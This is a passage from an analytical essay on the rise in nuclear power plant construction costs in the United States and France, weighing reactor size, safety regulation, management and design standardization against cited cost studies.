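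When EDF moved to 1,300-megawatt reactors, the cost per kilowatt should have fallen by about 17 percent, assuming a scaling exponent of 0.5, but it rose by 14 percent. The largest increase came earlier, while every reactor was a 900-megawatt unit, so French costs could rise a good deal without any change in size. In proportional terms, that increase accounts for half of the whole rise from the CP0 to the N4 series. The P'4 series, which introduced the French redesign, cost slightly less than the P4. However, these figures leave out engineering, which would add most to new designs, so they may understate the cost of redesign.

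Grubler's view of safety is also weaker than the rest of his argument. He based it on why institutions wanted new designs, and had no breakdown of what each change cost. A company may redesign a reactor for commercial reasons and still spend much of the extra money on safety features.

### Whether experience made reactors more complex

In a more ambitious version of the argument, experience itself is the cause. Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, named this the Bupp-Derian-Komanoff-Taylor hypothesis after four analysts of nuclear costs. As Grubler summarizes it, the more an industry uses a technology like nuclear power, the more complex the technology becomes, and the added complexity limits or reverses the savings from learning. In Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's account, experience led vendors and utilities to build bigger reactors, which were more complex and took longer to finish.

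Unlike the other account, Grubler's includes rising safety standards among the sources of complexity, because operating more plants exposes more unexpected problems. In his version, experience raises costs partly through stricter safety rules, so evidence that the rules were expensive would not count against the hypothesis. This makes the hypothesis hard to test against the regulatory explanation.

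The hypothesis explains why costs could rise in France without constant changes in the rules. It is less convincing as a claim that costs must rise as a technology grows more complex. Computer chips have become far more complex with experience and also much cheaper. By Grubler's figures, French operating costs stayed flat after 1984, even though EDF was running a larger and more varied fleet and had to adjust its output to demand. The hypothesis therefore also has to explain why reactor builders in particular could not learn fast enough to keep up with the complexity. The usual explanation is that they built too few units and made each one too large.

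### Do large units generally learn more slowly?

Wilson and colleagues tested that idea by comparing the learning rates of energy technologies with their unit sizes, which ranged from about a billionth of a megawatt to more than a thousand megawatts. Technologies with smaller units tended to have higher learning rates. Unit size accounted for 33 percent of the variation in both the conventional learning rate and the "descaled" rate, which counts units instead of megawatts. Judging from the reported significance levels, the samples included about 30 technologies for the conventional rate and about 15 for the descaled one.

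This relationship is real but loose, since two-thirds of the variation has other sources. It also spans twelve orders of magnitude in size, while the French move from 900 to 1,300 megawatts spans less than a fifth of one. A pattern that separates tiny devices from power stations is weak evidence about the difference between two power stations. Nuclear power also had one of the lowest learning rates in the sample, along with flue-gas desulfurization, which removes sulfur from coal-plant exhaust. Both fell well below the general pattern, so size cannot be the whole reason for their poor results.

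The same study examined cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to rise with project size for nuclear, other thermal and hydroelectric plants, and to fall for wind and solar. A big solar farm is a large project made of small, standard units, so this supports the view that large units are riskier than large projects. But overruns don't show whether costs rise from one project to the next.

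Wilson and colleagues also report that studies that control for learning find economies of unit scale in several technologies, including nuclear power. A large reactor could therefore be cheaper per unit of capacity than a small one built with the same skill, while an industry that builds only large reactors improves more slowly.

### American estimates of the effect of size

The Energy Information Administration's study of American plants found both effects in the same data. With construction time held fixed, a plant with 1 percent more capacity cost about 0.6 percent less per kilowatt, close to what engineers had predicted. But it also took about 0.7 percent longer to build. For a plant 25 percent larger, the direct saving was 12 percent, but construction took 18 percent longer, which was associated with a 22 percent increase in cost. Overall, the larger plant cost about 7 percent more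 per kilowatt.

The net effect depends on why larger plants took longer to build. They may have been harder to manage, which is the explanation the size argument relies on. The Energy Information Administration suggested that regulators may also have examined them more strictly, and that utilities may have deliberately delayed them when electricity demand was lower than expected. Because construction time was also a proxy for rule changes, a larger plant might have kept more of its direct saving in an industry with stable rules.

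The net effect is also small compared with the overall rise in costs. At that rate, doubling the size of a plant would raise its cost per kilowatt by about a quarter. Average overnight costs in the same study rose nearly fourfold, from $623 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to $2,346 for those begun in 1974–75, in 1982 dollars.

Other American estimates vary widely. Canterbery's *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* reports that doubling a plant's size cut overnight cost per kilowatt by 13 percent in a study by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, and by 47 percent in one by Robin Cantor and James Hewlett, who had also worked on the government study. In both, longer construction largely canceled the saving. A table in conference slides by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque lists a net cost increase of 0.13 percent for each 1 percent of extra size in Cantor and Hewlett's study. This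 is compatible with the 47 percent saving if only one of the two figures holds construction time fixed. The same table gives 0.17 percent for a 1982 study by the economist Martin Zimmerman.

Some studies found that unit size had almost no effect on cost. William Mooz of the RAND Corporation found some economies of scale in his first sample of 39 reactors and none when he enlarged it to 55. *Power plant economy of scale and cost trends*, a University of Tennessee analysis, estimated an exponent of 0.94, or a saving of only 4 percent when size doubles, and found no saving at all among large units. At the other extreme, one regression in Phung's survey implies an exponent of 0.25, or a saving of about 40 percent.

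American studies agree reasonably well that utilities gained little from building bigger reactors, once the extra construction time is counted, but their estimates vary too widely to be conclusive. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque nonetheless call the American evidence against economies of scale conclusive. They cite Zimmerman, Cantor and Hewlett, and Krautmann and Solow's *Economies of Scale in Nuclear Power Generation* (1988) as finding that larger reactors cost more per megawatt. Krautmann and Solow warn against extrapolating from the industry's past, because the regulatory environment kept changing while the basic technology stayed much the same. Reactor size does not come close to explaining most of the cost increase under any of these estimates.

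### What the French regression can show

France looks like a better place to isolate the effect of size, since one company, EDF, built every reactor under fairly stable rules. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used the audit court's cost figures for all 29 pairs of reactors. They modeled the logarithm of cost per megawatt as a function of capacity, construction time, three measures of experience, and two measures of how reliably the reactors later ran. The experience measures were the number of reactors EDF had already completed in total, the number of the same size, and the number of the same type.

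An ordinary regression found no significant effect for any of the variables. It estimated that a 1 percent larger pair of reactors cost 0.25 percent less per megawatt, but the standard error was 1.2 percentage points, so the true effect could have been a large saving or a large cost increase. EDF had built its reactors in order of size, so capacity had a correlation of 0.87 with total experience and 0.82 with construction time. With so much overlap, the variance of the capacity estimate was 88 times what it would have been if capacity had been unrelated to the other variables.

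Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then used principal component regression, which replaces the original variables with uncorrelated weighted mixtures called components. The analyst keeps the most useful components, estimates how cost varies with them, and converts the result into effects for the original variables. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque kept two of the seven components. One accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the explanatory variables and combined capacity, total experience and construction time in nearly equal parts. The other accounted for 33 percent and contrasted experience of similar reactors with later unplanned outages and shutdowns.

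All seven effects were now statistically significant. A 1 percent increase in capacity was associated with a cost per megawatt about 1 percent higher, as was a 1 percent increase in construction time. Each reactor that EDF had already completed was associated with a 1.2 percent higher cost, but each one of the same type was associated with a 0.6 percent lower cost. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque concluded that building bigger reactors was the main cause of the increase in costs and that repeating a type saved money.

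The published effects are too large to be right. Compared with the average 900-megawatt pair, the N4 pairs had about 60 percent more capacity, took about twice as long to build, and came after nearly 40 more completed reactors. Together, the coefficients for those three variables imply that an N4 should have cost about five times as much per megawatt, but it cost 38 percent more. The model's other variables could reduce the predicted cost by at most about half.

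The likely cause is an error in converting the results back to ordinary units. The published coefficients match a calculation that divides by the standard deviation of each explanatory variable but doesn't multiply by the standard deviation of the logarithm of cost, which is 0.17. With that multiplication included, the three variables predict an increase of about 32 percent, close to the real one. A 1 percent increase in capacity is then associated with a cost increase of only about 0.2 percent, and the move from 900 to 1,450 megawatts with an increase of about 9 percent. With the published coefficient, the increase for that move would be 65 percent, which is the entire rise in cost from the CP0 to the N4 series.

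Correcting the arithmetic still wouldn't isolate the effect of size. The method estimates how cost varies with each component, which is a weighted combination of the variables, and then divides that estimate among the variables according to their weights. In some versions of the model, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque kept only one component, and nearly every variable had exactly the same statistical significance because the coefficients were all multiples of a single estimate. The main version derives the coefficients of seven variables from two estimates.

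The regression therefore shows that French costs rose as reactors became larger, construction took longer and the number already built grew, but it cannot show which of these mattered. The calendar year or the number of safety requirements, if included in the model, would probably have joined the same component and received a similar share of the effect. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that EDF gradually added safety improvements to new reactors even though the formal rules were stable. They also found that reactors with fewer unplanned outages and shutdowns had cost more, and took this as evidence that safety had contributed to the increase. But outages and shutdowns also depend on how well EDF ran the plants, so they are a poor measure of what safety features cost to build.

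The cost figures give better support to the finding about repeated types. In each of the last three series, the first pair to enter service was the most expensive. The second pair of P4 reactors at Paluel cost 24 percent less per megawatt than the first, a saving similar to the one from Chooz to Civaux. In the earliest series, however, costs rose slightly from Fessenheim to Bugey. Some of the saving at Paluel may also reflect site work that EDF charged to the first pair. Still, these comparisons hold size fixed, which the regression cannot do, and they suggest that French builders could learn to build large reactors more cheaply when the design stayed the same.

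### Other large plants

If size were enough to cause escalation, large coal plants should have risen in cost too. American utilities built them in the same years as nuclear plants, often with the same contractors. Komanoff, writing in Multinational Monitor (1986), reports that a Harvard-MIT team found nuclear construction costs rising two to three times as fast as those of coal plants between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. The University of Tennessee analysis put the annual increases at 9.3 percent for nuclear plants and 4 percent for coal, although their scale exponents, which measure how cost changes with plant size, were almost identical.

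Reactors of similar size also differed greatly in cost. Hope Creek cost three times as much per kilowatt as Catawba 2, although both have a capacity of about 1,100 megawatts. Builders in parts of Asia have completed large reactors at much lower cost than builders in the United States.

The best reply is that complexity matters more than size. A coal plant needs neither a containment building nor emergency core cooling. A reactor of the same capacity has many more systems that must work together and keep working after an accident, so a late change to one is more likely to disturb others. Larger units make this worse because each takes longer to build and fewer of them are built. On this account, a large reactor is vulnerable to disruption, and its cost depends on how much disruption occurs. This fits the coal and Asian comparisons better than a claim about size alone, but it gives up much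 of the original argument, because many of the extra systems exist for safety, and in the United States the requirements for them kept changing during construction.

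## The case that safety regulation caused the rise

Many of the systems that make a reactor complex are there because regulators required them. According to the regulatory explanation, reactors became far more expensive than the coal plants utilities were building in the same years because the list of requirements grew and changed quickly. In *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject*, Komanoff (1985) put the capital cost of a nuclear plant (construction plus financing) at 1.05 times that of a coal plant in 1971 and 1.5 times in 1978. For plants built in the 1980s, the ratio was between 2 and 2.5. Coal plants also faced new rules, and the 1978 figure includes the equipment they needed to remove sulfur dioxide from their exhaust.

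Komanoff was a critic of nuclear economics, but supporters of nuclear power make much the same argument. In an article for the Breakthrough Institute, Ted Nordhaus points out that opponents long accepted that strict rules had made reactors expensive, because they thought reactors could not be both safe and cheap. Nordhaus agrees that the rules raised costs but thinks they improved safety very little.

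### How rules add to the cost of a plant

Safety rules can raise costs by requiring extra equipment and proof that each part is sound, by changing during construction, and by delaying the project through hearings and reviews.

The most visible changes were additions to the design. Komanoff's 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, which IFP quotes at length, describes those made in the 1970s. Designers strengthened buildings and added pipe restraints to withstand earthquakes. They separated backup equipment from primary equipment so that one fire or flood could not disable both. They shielded equipment from flying fragments of broken machinery and installed more instruments and power supplies. Each addition needed its own supports, wiring and calculations. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade group, estimated that these changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labor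 per unit of capacity during the decade and tripled the design engineering. IFP also cites a lower estimate from Oak Ridge, that quantities of materials rose by 25 to 50 percent between the early 1970s and 1980.

A new rule costs more to meet if it is issued during construction. If a pipe has to pass through a steel beam, a designer can include the opening in the beam's design. Once the beam is in place, a crew has to cut and reinforce it, or engineers have to reroute the pipe and check what else the new route disturbs. Other crews may have to wait. Contractors were also unwilling to quote a fixed price for work that might change, so utilities reimbursed their spending and added a fee. These cost-plus contracts gave contractors little reason to economize. Komanoff wrote that utilities were building reactors in an "environment of constant change" where they could not control or estimate costs.

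A 1980 study of craft workers at nuclear sites, also cited by IFP, found that each week they lost 11 hours because materials or tools were unavailable, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours, about a seventh of a 40-hour week, to redoing work. Changing rules can also cause shortages and crowding, but so can bad planning, and the hours alone do not show which was responsible.

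Regulators also want evidence that safety-related parts will work after an accident. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers who found two components in each other's way had to tag and document the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing before they could move one. This took days or weeks and happened thousands of times. For every safety-related circuit, the builder recorded the type of wire, the crew that installed it, the reel it came from and the manufacturer's test.

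Such records can cost more than the part. Nuclear concrete uses the same reinforcing steel as ordinary concrete, but a 2017 estimate cited by IFP attributes 23 percent of the cost of a nuclear plant's concrete and 41 percent of the cost of its structural steel to quality control. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, found that some nuclear-grade components cost 50 times as much as their ordinary industrial equivalents. Many manufacturers do not bother to qualify, so those that do face less competition. The standards also kept changing. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, committees revised some industry codes as often as every six months, usually making them stricter, and some of the codes had the force of law.

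The cost of a hearing or review depends on when it causes delay. Before construction, the utility has spent relatively little, but in the earlier example, a year's delay to a nearly finished 1,300-megawatt plant added about $410 million. The review for an operating license ran alongside construction, so a long one was expensive only if it delayed the plant's completion. Disputes between agencies could also stop work. The Cato Institute recounts that one halted construction of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for more than half a year after the plant had been authorized.

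Cohen's *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants* (1979) studied public participation in plant licensing between 1967 and 1978. Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) summarizes a related article in which Cohen compared construction-permit applications from the same year. Hearings lasted about 11 months longer when opponents raised objections about accidents, and about 6 months longer when the objections concerned the environmental review. Yet hearing boards rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections. Procedural objections had no measurable effect on hearing length. Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from regulators' uncertainty about safety rather than from opponents' legal tactics.

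State governments became more involved at the operating-license stage. Benson found that reviews took about 9 percent longer when a state's participation, measured by the documents it filed, was one standard deviation higher. The most prominent case was Shoreham, where New York State and Suffolk County argued that evacuating Long Island after an accident would be impossible. Shoreham was the most expensive reactor in the American sample described earlier.

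### Measuring the growth of regulation

The most quoted measure is the number of regulatory guides, documents in which the regulator's staff explain acceptable ways to meet the rules. Komanoff counted 21 in 1971 and 143 in 1978. But the guides were not binding, and the AEC issued the first ones only in November 1970, so the count cannot show how much stricter regulation was in the 1970s than in the 1960s. Benson adds that many early guides may have explained existing requirements. His count of revisions is better evidence of regulatory instability, since a revised guide changes advice that designers may already have followed. The staff first revised guides in 1972 and made 30 revisions in 1978.

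IFP also cites a 1980 study, without naming it, which found that new regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent and its labor requirements by 137 percent. This is probably Paik and Schriver's paper from that year, whose title refers to the effect of regulation on capital costs and manual labor. By that estimate, regulation alone multiplied the cost by almost 2.8. In the Energy Information Administration's data, average overnight costs rose by a factor of 3.8 over roughly the same years. If both figures are adjusted for inflation, regulation would account for most of the increase.

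IFP does not explain how the study separated regulation from other changes, and without that explanation the estimate deserves little weight. The Energy Information Administration tested a weighted count of regulations that earlier researchers had used and found that it predicted costs no better than the date construction began. Almost any measure that rose steadily during the 1970s would have predicted costs equally well. Eash-Gates and colleagues' engineering analysis avoids this problem, and its estimate for a later period is lower, at 30 percent or more of the increase.

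The Energy Information Administration found that, with other factors held constant, a plant begun one year later cost about 9 percent more. At that rate, costs would roughly double over the eight years between its 1966–67 and 1974–75 groups. Average construction time rose from 91 to 132 months between the same groups, which, based on the relationship reported earlier, is associated with a further cost increase of about 55 percent. Regulation probably contributed to both effects, but neither the start date nor the construction time measures regulation alone.

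Growth in the industry may have led to stricter rules. What is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* describes Komanoff's suggestion that the size of the fleet was the strongest influence on cost. If the number of reactors doubles, each must become half as likely to have an accident to keep the total risk constant. A larger fleet also reveals more faults. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned a room full of cables, and the Cato Institute accepts that such experience gave some of the rules a justification. Regulators had not considered earthquakes in reactor design until a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. On this account, new rules were one way experience raised costs, and almost any serious attempt to build hundreds of reactors would have led to them.

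### Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island

Nordhaus argues that American costs rose in two distinct steps, each after a major revision of the rules. He disputes the usual account, "regulatory ratcheting", in which costs rise gradually as rules accumulate.

The first followed a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Local opponents argued that the AEC had not complied with the National Environmental Policy Act, a new law that required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions. In July 1971 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed. (The AEC did not appeal, so this was not a Supreme Court decision, as Nordhaus calls it.) The AEC now had to prepare its own environmental impact statement for each plant and consider environmental effects other than radiation. Licensing stopped for 18 months to two years while the agency changed its procedures.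 Nordhaus reports that reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25 percent more on average and took over two years longer than those completed before the ruling.

Licensing times did rise sharply. In Benson's data, the average construction-permit review took 14 months for permits issued before the ruling, 40 months for applications under review at the time, and 33 months for later applications. But reviews were already getting longer in the late 1960s. A one-time disruption from environmental paperwork also cannot explain why operating-license reviews kept lengthening during the 1970s, from an average of 21 months before the ruling to 82 months for applications filed after it.

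In 1972 the AEC also began 18 months of hearings on emergency core cooling, and it then applied the new criteria even to reactors that already had licenses. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, cite estimates of $4 million per reactor for new emergency-cooling requirements and $12 million for water intakes, noise reduction and other measures. A 1,000-megawatt plant cost about $250 million at the average reported for plants finished in 1973, so these items came to about 6 percent of the plant's cost. If regulation caused the whole 25 percent increase, most of it must have come from other requirements or from delay and disruption.

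The second step Nordhaus describes followed the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. The NRC paused licensing until February 1980 and introduced hundreds of requirements, including ones for containment, fire protection and backup cooling. Many applied to plants already operating or under construction. The 2.8-fold rise in median cost mentioned earlier is for reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and finished later. Their median construction time was 2.2 times that of reactors finished before the accident. Because these are overnight costs, interest does not explain the increase. In their 2016 study, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus took this as a sign that licensing, regulatory delays and backfits had contributed significantly.

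The new requirements would have had a much smaller effect on a plant not yet under construction. IFP cites an estimate that they added 10 percent to a new plant's labor cost and 15 percent to its materials. Almost all of the near-tripling must therefore come from disruption to unfinished plants or from causes other than the accident. Eash-Gates and colleagues found some direct evidence of disruption, as the rate at which crews installed materials fell steeply between 1979 and 1980.

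But the comparison exaggerates the accident's effect because it groups plants by when they were finished. A plant begun in 1968 and still unfinished in 1979 was already well behind schedule. The group finished after the accident therefore contains the slowest of the older projects, along with plants begun under the stricter rules of the mid-1970s. It would have had higher costs and longer construction times even without the accident.

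Costs rise more smoothly when plants are sorted by the year construction began. In the Energy Information Administration's data, average overnight cost was $623 per kilowatt for plants started in 1966–67, $1,062 for 1968–69, $1,407 for 1970–71 and $1,891 for 1972–73, all in 1982 dollars. The second group cost 70 percent more than the first, although both were started before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and, at their average construction times, would have been finished before Three Mile Island. The ruling could have affected the second group more, because more of its work remained in 1971. Even so, these averages fit a steady build-up of rules and other pressures at least as well as they fit two separate jumps after the ruling and the accident.

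### The dispute over low doses of radiation

Nordhaus and other critics argue that the rules aim to prevent harm too small to detect. Regulators assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, with no level below which radiation is harmless. This is the linear no-threshold model:

extra cancer deaths = r × N × d

Here N is the number of people exposed, d is their average dose in rem, and r is the risk per rem, usually taken as about 0.0005. About 2 million people living near Three Mile Island received an average of 0.002 rem from the accident. The model predicts two deaths among them, too few for any study to detect in a population where roughly 400,000 people would die of cancer anyway. Critics infer that regulators are spending money on a theoretical risk, but defenders of the model can reply that an effect too small to detect may still be real.

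The model supports a second rule, that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. An operator must keep doses below the legal limit and reduce them further where it reasonably can. If every dose does some harm, every reduction has some benefit, so the requirement has no natural stopping point. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, argues that ALARA inevitably pushes the cost of nuclear power up to that of its competitors. In his view, what counts as reasonable depends on what the industry can afford, so regulators can add requirements as long as nuclear power is cheaper.

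American costs rose past that point, however. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, Komanoff calculated that a nuclear plant could cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much to build as a coal plant and still break even over its lifetime. In the 1980s the ratio was at least 2. ALARA also cannot explain why the United States did worse than other countries, because every country has adopted it, as IFP notes. The US Navy follows it too and has often kept the cost of its nuclear vessels under control. Countries may interpret "reasonably" differently, but that would be a difference in how regulators applied the rule.

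ALARA's effect is clearest in an operating plant, where it governs how long people work near radioactive equipment and how much effort goes into planning and shielding that work. It also affects the layout and shielding of a new plant, but none of IFP, Nordhaus or Devanney estimates how much this adds to construction cost. Devanney says he cannot name the regulations responsible because there is no single one. The changes Komanoff listed for the 1970s were mostly meant to stop accidents, and a utility has reason to prevent a meltdown whatever the effects of low doses, because it would lose the reactor. The dose model affects the estimated harm from a release, so it may have influenced how strict those requirements became. It may therefore have raised construction costs, but there is no reliable figure for how much.

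Public opinion also limits what changing the model could achieve. The NRC once proposed to exempt radioactive materials from its controls if they exposed nobody to more than 0.001 rem a year. Protests followed, five states banned the waste from their landfills, and the agency put the policy on hold.

### Shortages, falling demand and poor management

Costs were rising before regulation expanded. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the increase between 1966 and 1970 to bottlenecks, after annual orders jumped from 7 reactors in 1965 to 31 in 1967. In a 1970 survey of delayed projects, labor trouble affected 28 plants, licensing 25, and late delivery of pressure vessels 21. Montgomery and Quirk think regulation became the main cause after 1970. The cost per kilowatt of newly completed reactors rose by 136 percent between 1972 and 1976, while general construction prices rose by 49 percent.

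Utilities were also canceling reactors well before Three Mile Island. Montgomery and Quirk's figures show 47 cancellations from 1970 to 1977, and cancellations exceeded new orders in 1975 and 1976. The accident therefore cannot have started the industry's decline. The early cancellations are weaker evidence against regulation in general, because rules had been multiplying since about 1970 and several utilities said they chose coal partly because nuclear costs were rising.

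Many of the cancellations and delays had causes other than regulation. After the 1973 oil shock, electricity demand grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and some utilities could not raise enough money to keep building. In 1974 the schedules of 36 percent of nuclear units under construction slipped by an average of two years, mostly because utilities had chosen to slow the work. Those delays still exposed the plants to two more years of changing rules.

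Interest rates explain less of the rise. According to the Energy Information Administration, about three-quarters of the real increase in total cost came from using more labor, materials and equipment. The rest included financing, longer construction, and higher relative prices for labor and materials. Real interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, but they rose sharply afterwards, which badly hurt unfinished plants.

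Management is a more serious rival explanation, because plants built under the same federal rules had very different costs. With other factors held constant, utilities that managed their own construction spent about 35 percent less than those that hired outside managers. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, contrasted failed projects such as Zimmer and Marble Hill with plants that were producing cheap, reliable electricity. Some utilities also had little reason to control spending, since state regulators usually let them recover it from customers. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER 2026) describes this arrangement as insurance for utilities that committed to an experimental technology.

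Strict rules and bad management probably made each other worse. A poor drawing at a coal plant might delay a crew by an afternoon, while the same mistake at Diablo Canyon could start weeks of documented review. Komanoff blamed both new safety requirements and the failure to manage construction around them. His account fits the variation between plants better than regulation alone does, but it also means that no single percentage can fully separate their effects.

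### Rising costs under stable French rules

If regulation is the general explanation, it must also explain why French overnight costs rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 while the formal rules stayed stable.

Defenders of the regulatory explanation reply that safety requirements can become stricter without new laws. EDF's first reactors were American designs, so they could include changes that Westinghouse had made for American regulators. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque noted that EDF then added safety improvements to later series. Nordhaus points to the latest French design, the EPR, which has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as earlier reactors. He doubts that the EPR could ever become as cheap as those reactors, however many are built.

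The argument is persuasive for the EPR, whose extra systems are easy to identify. It is difficult to test for the older series because nobody has published the cost of each safety improvement. Stricter safety standards might explain the 29 percent cost increase between the CP0 and CP2 series, all 900-megawatt reactors, but so could other factors.

France differed more clearly in the timing of changes. IFP quotes a head of EDF who told engineers with good ideas to save them for the next series because "right now, we change nothing." New requirements could make the next series more expensive, but they seldom forced crews to tear out finished work, whereas in the United States they often did. This would explain why costs rose in both countries but rose much more in the United States. France later had similar trouble at Flamanville, where new requirements arrived while manufacturers were already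 making large components for an EPR, and disputes over how to interpret them added years to the project.

### What the rules bought in safety

Nordhaus thinks the later rules added little safety, because reactors were already very safe. Three Mile Island caused no detectable harm to public health, although the plant had none of the protections that the NRC required afterwards. But half the core melted and the owner lost a new reactor, so there was a strong financial case for preventing another such accident, regardless of the risk to the public.

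Benson tested whether plants that received more scrutiny were safer. He measured safety by the number of licensee event reports, which operators must file after events such as unplanned shutdowns, safety equipment failures and breaches of operating limits. He used monthly counts for 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020 and adjusted for age, size, ownership, state politics and the experience of the firms that built each plant. Reactors whose operating-license reviews took 1 percent longer filed about 0.4 percent fewer reports. By that estimate, the near-quadrupling of average review times after Calvert Cliffs corresponds to 42 percent fewer reports.

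The result held when Benson changed the model, with estimates ranging from 0.27 to 0.51 percent. He found no such relationship for the length of the construction-permit review, the number of amendments to a plant's safety reports, or the amount of state intervention. Some causes of delay may therefore have improved safety while others only added cost. Benson suggests the operating-license review mattered because it dealt with procedures and limits specific to each plant.

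These are correlations, and Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. Most of the reported events were minor, so the data are weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown. The gains from experience were much larger than those associated with licensing, since a typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. The method cannot detect the benefits of rules that applied to every reactor, such as the emergency-cooling criteria, because it compares reactors with one another. Those rules may have done the most to prevent serious accidents, and they were among those that forced changes to plants already built.

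## The case that custom designs and lack of repetition caused the rise

If many plants share a design, engineers can work out once how to meet a new rule and then copy the solution. American engineers often had to work it out plant by plant, because utilities bought reactors from four vendors and hired many different architect-engineers and construction firms. On this view, costs rose because few teams of firms built the same design more than once.

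The number of reactor models was not the main difference from France. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel sort 99 American reactors into 14 models, by cooling system and containment, and the 58 French ones into six. That is about seven reactors per model in the United States and ten in France. But an American reactor followed, on average, only two others of the same model by the same architect-engineer, while a French one, always by EDF, followed nine. (The French figure must count several series as one model, since six separate series would give an average of at most 5.4.)

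Much of what people learn on a nuclear project is specific to the firms involved. Lester and Crocker (1987), in *The Economic Organization of Nuclear Plant Projects*, note that designers work hard to learn what an operator expects, and that workers have to learn a site's procedures and how to work with its engineers and suppliers. Crews build the foundations first, but designers plan from the roof down because the foundations depend on the loads above them. The designers therefore need manufacturers' drawings of pumps and heaters before they can finish the foundation design. A team that has built the same plant before already has most of that information, but a new team has to collect it again, even for a familiar reactor model.

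### Learning from variety and from repetition

A country that repeats a single reactor design may repeat a poor one and never find out whether another would have been better. *Standardization, diversity and learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996) examined the trade-off between building several designs to see which works best and giving builders more practice with one.

Suppose that the first plant of any new design is equally likely to cost $4 billion or $6 billion, and that each doubling of experience with a design cuts its cost by 8 percent. If a country picks one design and repeats it, the expected cost is $5 billion for the first plant and $4.6 billion for the second. If it instead builds one plant of each of two designs and continues with the cheaper, it has built one fewer plant of the design it keeps, but that design's expected starting cost falls to $4.5 billion. Under these assumptions,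 trying both designs has the lower total expected cost by the fourth plant. Trying more than one design early in a long program is therefore worthwhile if builders wait for the results and then standardize.

American utilities did not wait to learn from their early plants before starting more. In the Energy Information Administration's sample of 75 plants, those begun in 1966–67 took an average of seven and a half years to build. By the end of 1973, before a typical plant from that group was finished, utilities had started 56 of the 75. They paid for a variety of designs but could not use most of what they could have learned from it. David and Rothwell blamed the lack of standardization for the "ballooning" of American construction costs.

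Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied the same reasoning to China. The country was then buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian vendors, partly because of financing constraints. He thought buying a mix of designs could be a sensible experiment if China later settled on one. But China would have to organize its program to learn from the differences, and might need to operate the plants before choosing.

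### A statistical test of repetition

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's study, a 2013 working paper that appeared in a journal in 2015, is the most direct test of whether repetition lowered costs. It covers the 99 American reactors and 29 pairs of French ones. They estimated equations for overnight cost and construction time together because each can affect the other. A utility may pay more to finish sooner, and problems on site can make a plant both late and expensive.

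To separate these effects, they needed something that changed construction time without directly changing cost. They used expected growth in electricity demand, which affects how urgently a utility wants its plant. This works only if demand has no other effect on costs. Fast-growing demand can lead many utilities to build at once and bid up prices, so the analysis controlled for labor and cement costs and for the number of reactors under construction.

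The main terms of their basic model are:

ln C = 1.933 ln T − 0.769 ln S − 0.142 ln E + 0.454 H + …

ln T = −1.235 ln D + 0.125 ln S + 0.009 ln E − 0.566 H + …

Here C is overnight cost per unit of capacity, T is construction time, S is the reactor's size, E is the architect-engineer's experience with the same model, and D is expected demand growth. H is a concentration index that measures how uniform the reactors under construction in a country are. It is the sum of the squares of each model's share of those reactors, so it equals 1 if every reactor is the same model and 0.2 if the reactors are split equally among five models. H averaged 0.15 in the United States and 0.47 in France.

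They also divided experience into four kinds, according to who had gained it and on what. In the table below, the effects on cost are estimated with construction time held fixed, and an asterisk marks a result significant at the 1 percent level.

| Whose experience, and with which model | Effect on cost | Effect on construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Same architect-engineer, same model | −0.142* | 0.009 |
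| Same architect-engineer, other models | 0.025 | 0.026* |
| Other architect-engineers, same model | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Other architect-engineers, other models | −0.068 | 0.141* |

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that experience lowered costs only when the same architect-engineer had already built the same reactor model. Neither a firm's total experience nor all firms' combined experience with a model had a significant effect on cost. After allowing for the small effect on construction time, a 1 percent increase in the relevant experience reduced cost by 0.124 percent. They describe this as a 12.4 percent saving on the second unit, but doubling experience at that rate saves only about 8 percent. In an alternative version of their statistical model, which assumes that most learning comes from the first few repetitions, the second unit costs about 15 percent less. Both estimates are consistent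 with the savings on repeated types that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found in France.

Experience with other reactor models was associated with longer construction. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel conclude that builders could not transfer what they had learned, but knowledge that doesn't transfer should have no effect on construction time. Other firms' experience with other models largely tracks the growth of the whole industry, so it probably also reflects stricter rules and other changes over time.

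Uniformity shortened construction, which the study attributes to fewer supply bottlenecks and a lighter workload for the regulator. Raising the uniformity index from the American average to the French one would have cut construction time by about 17 percent. Construction times for 286 reactors in six countries showed a similar pattern. However, uniformity alone did not guarantee fast construction. Britain had the most uniform program of the six and took an average of 8.6 years per reactor, while Japan's program was less uniform than France's and took 4.1.

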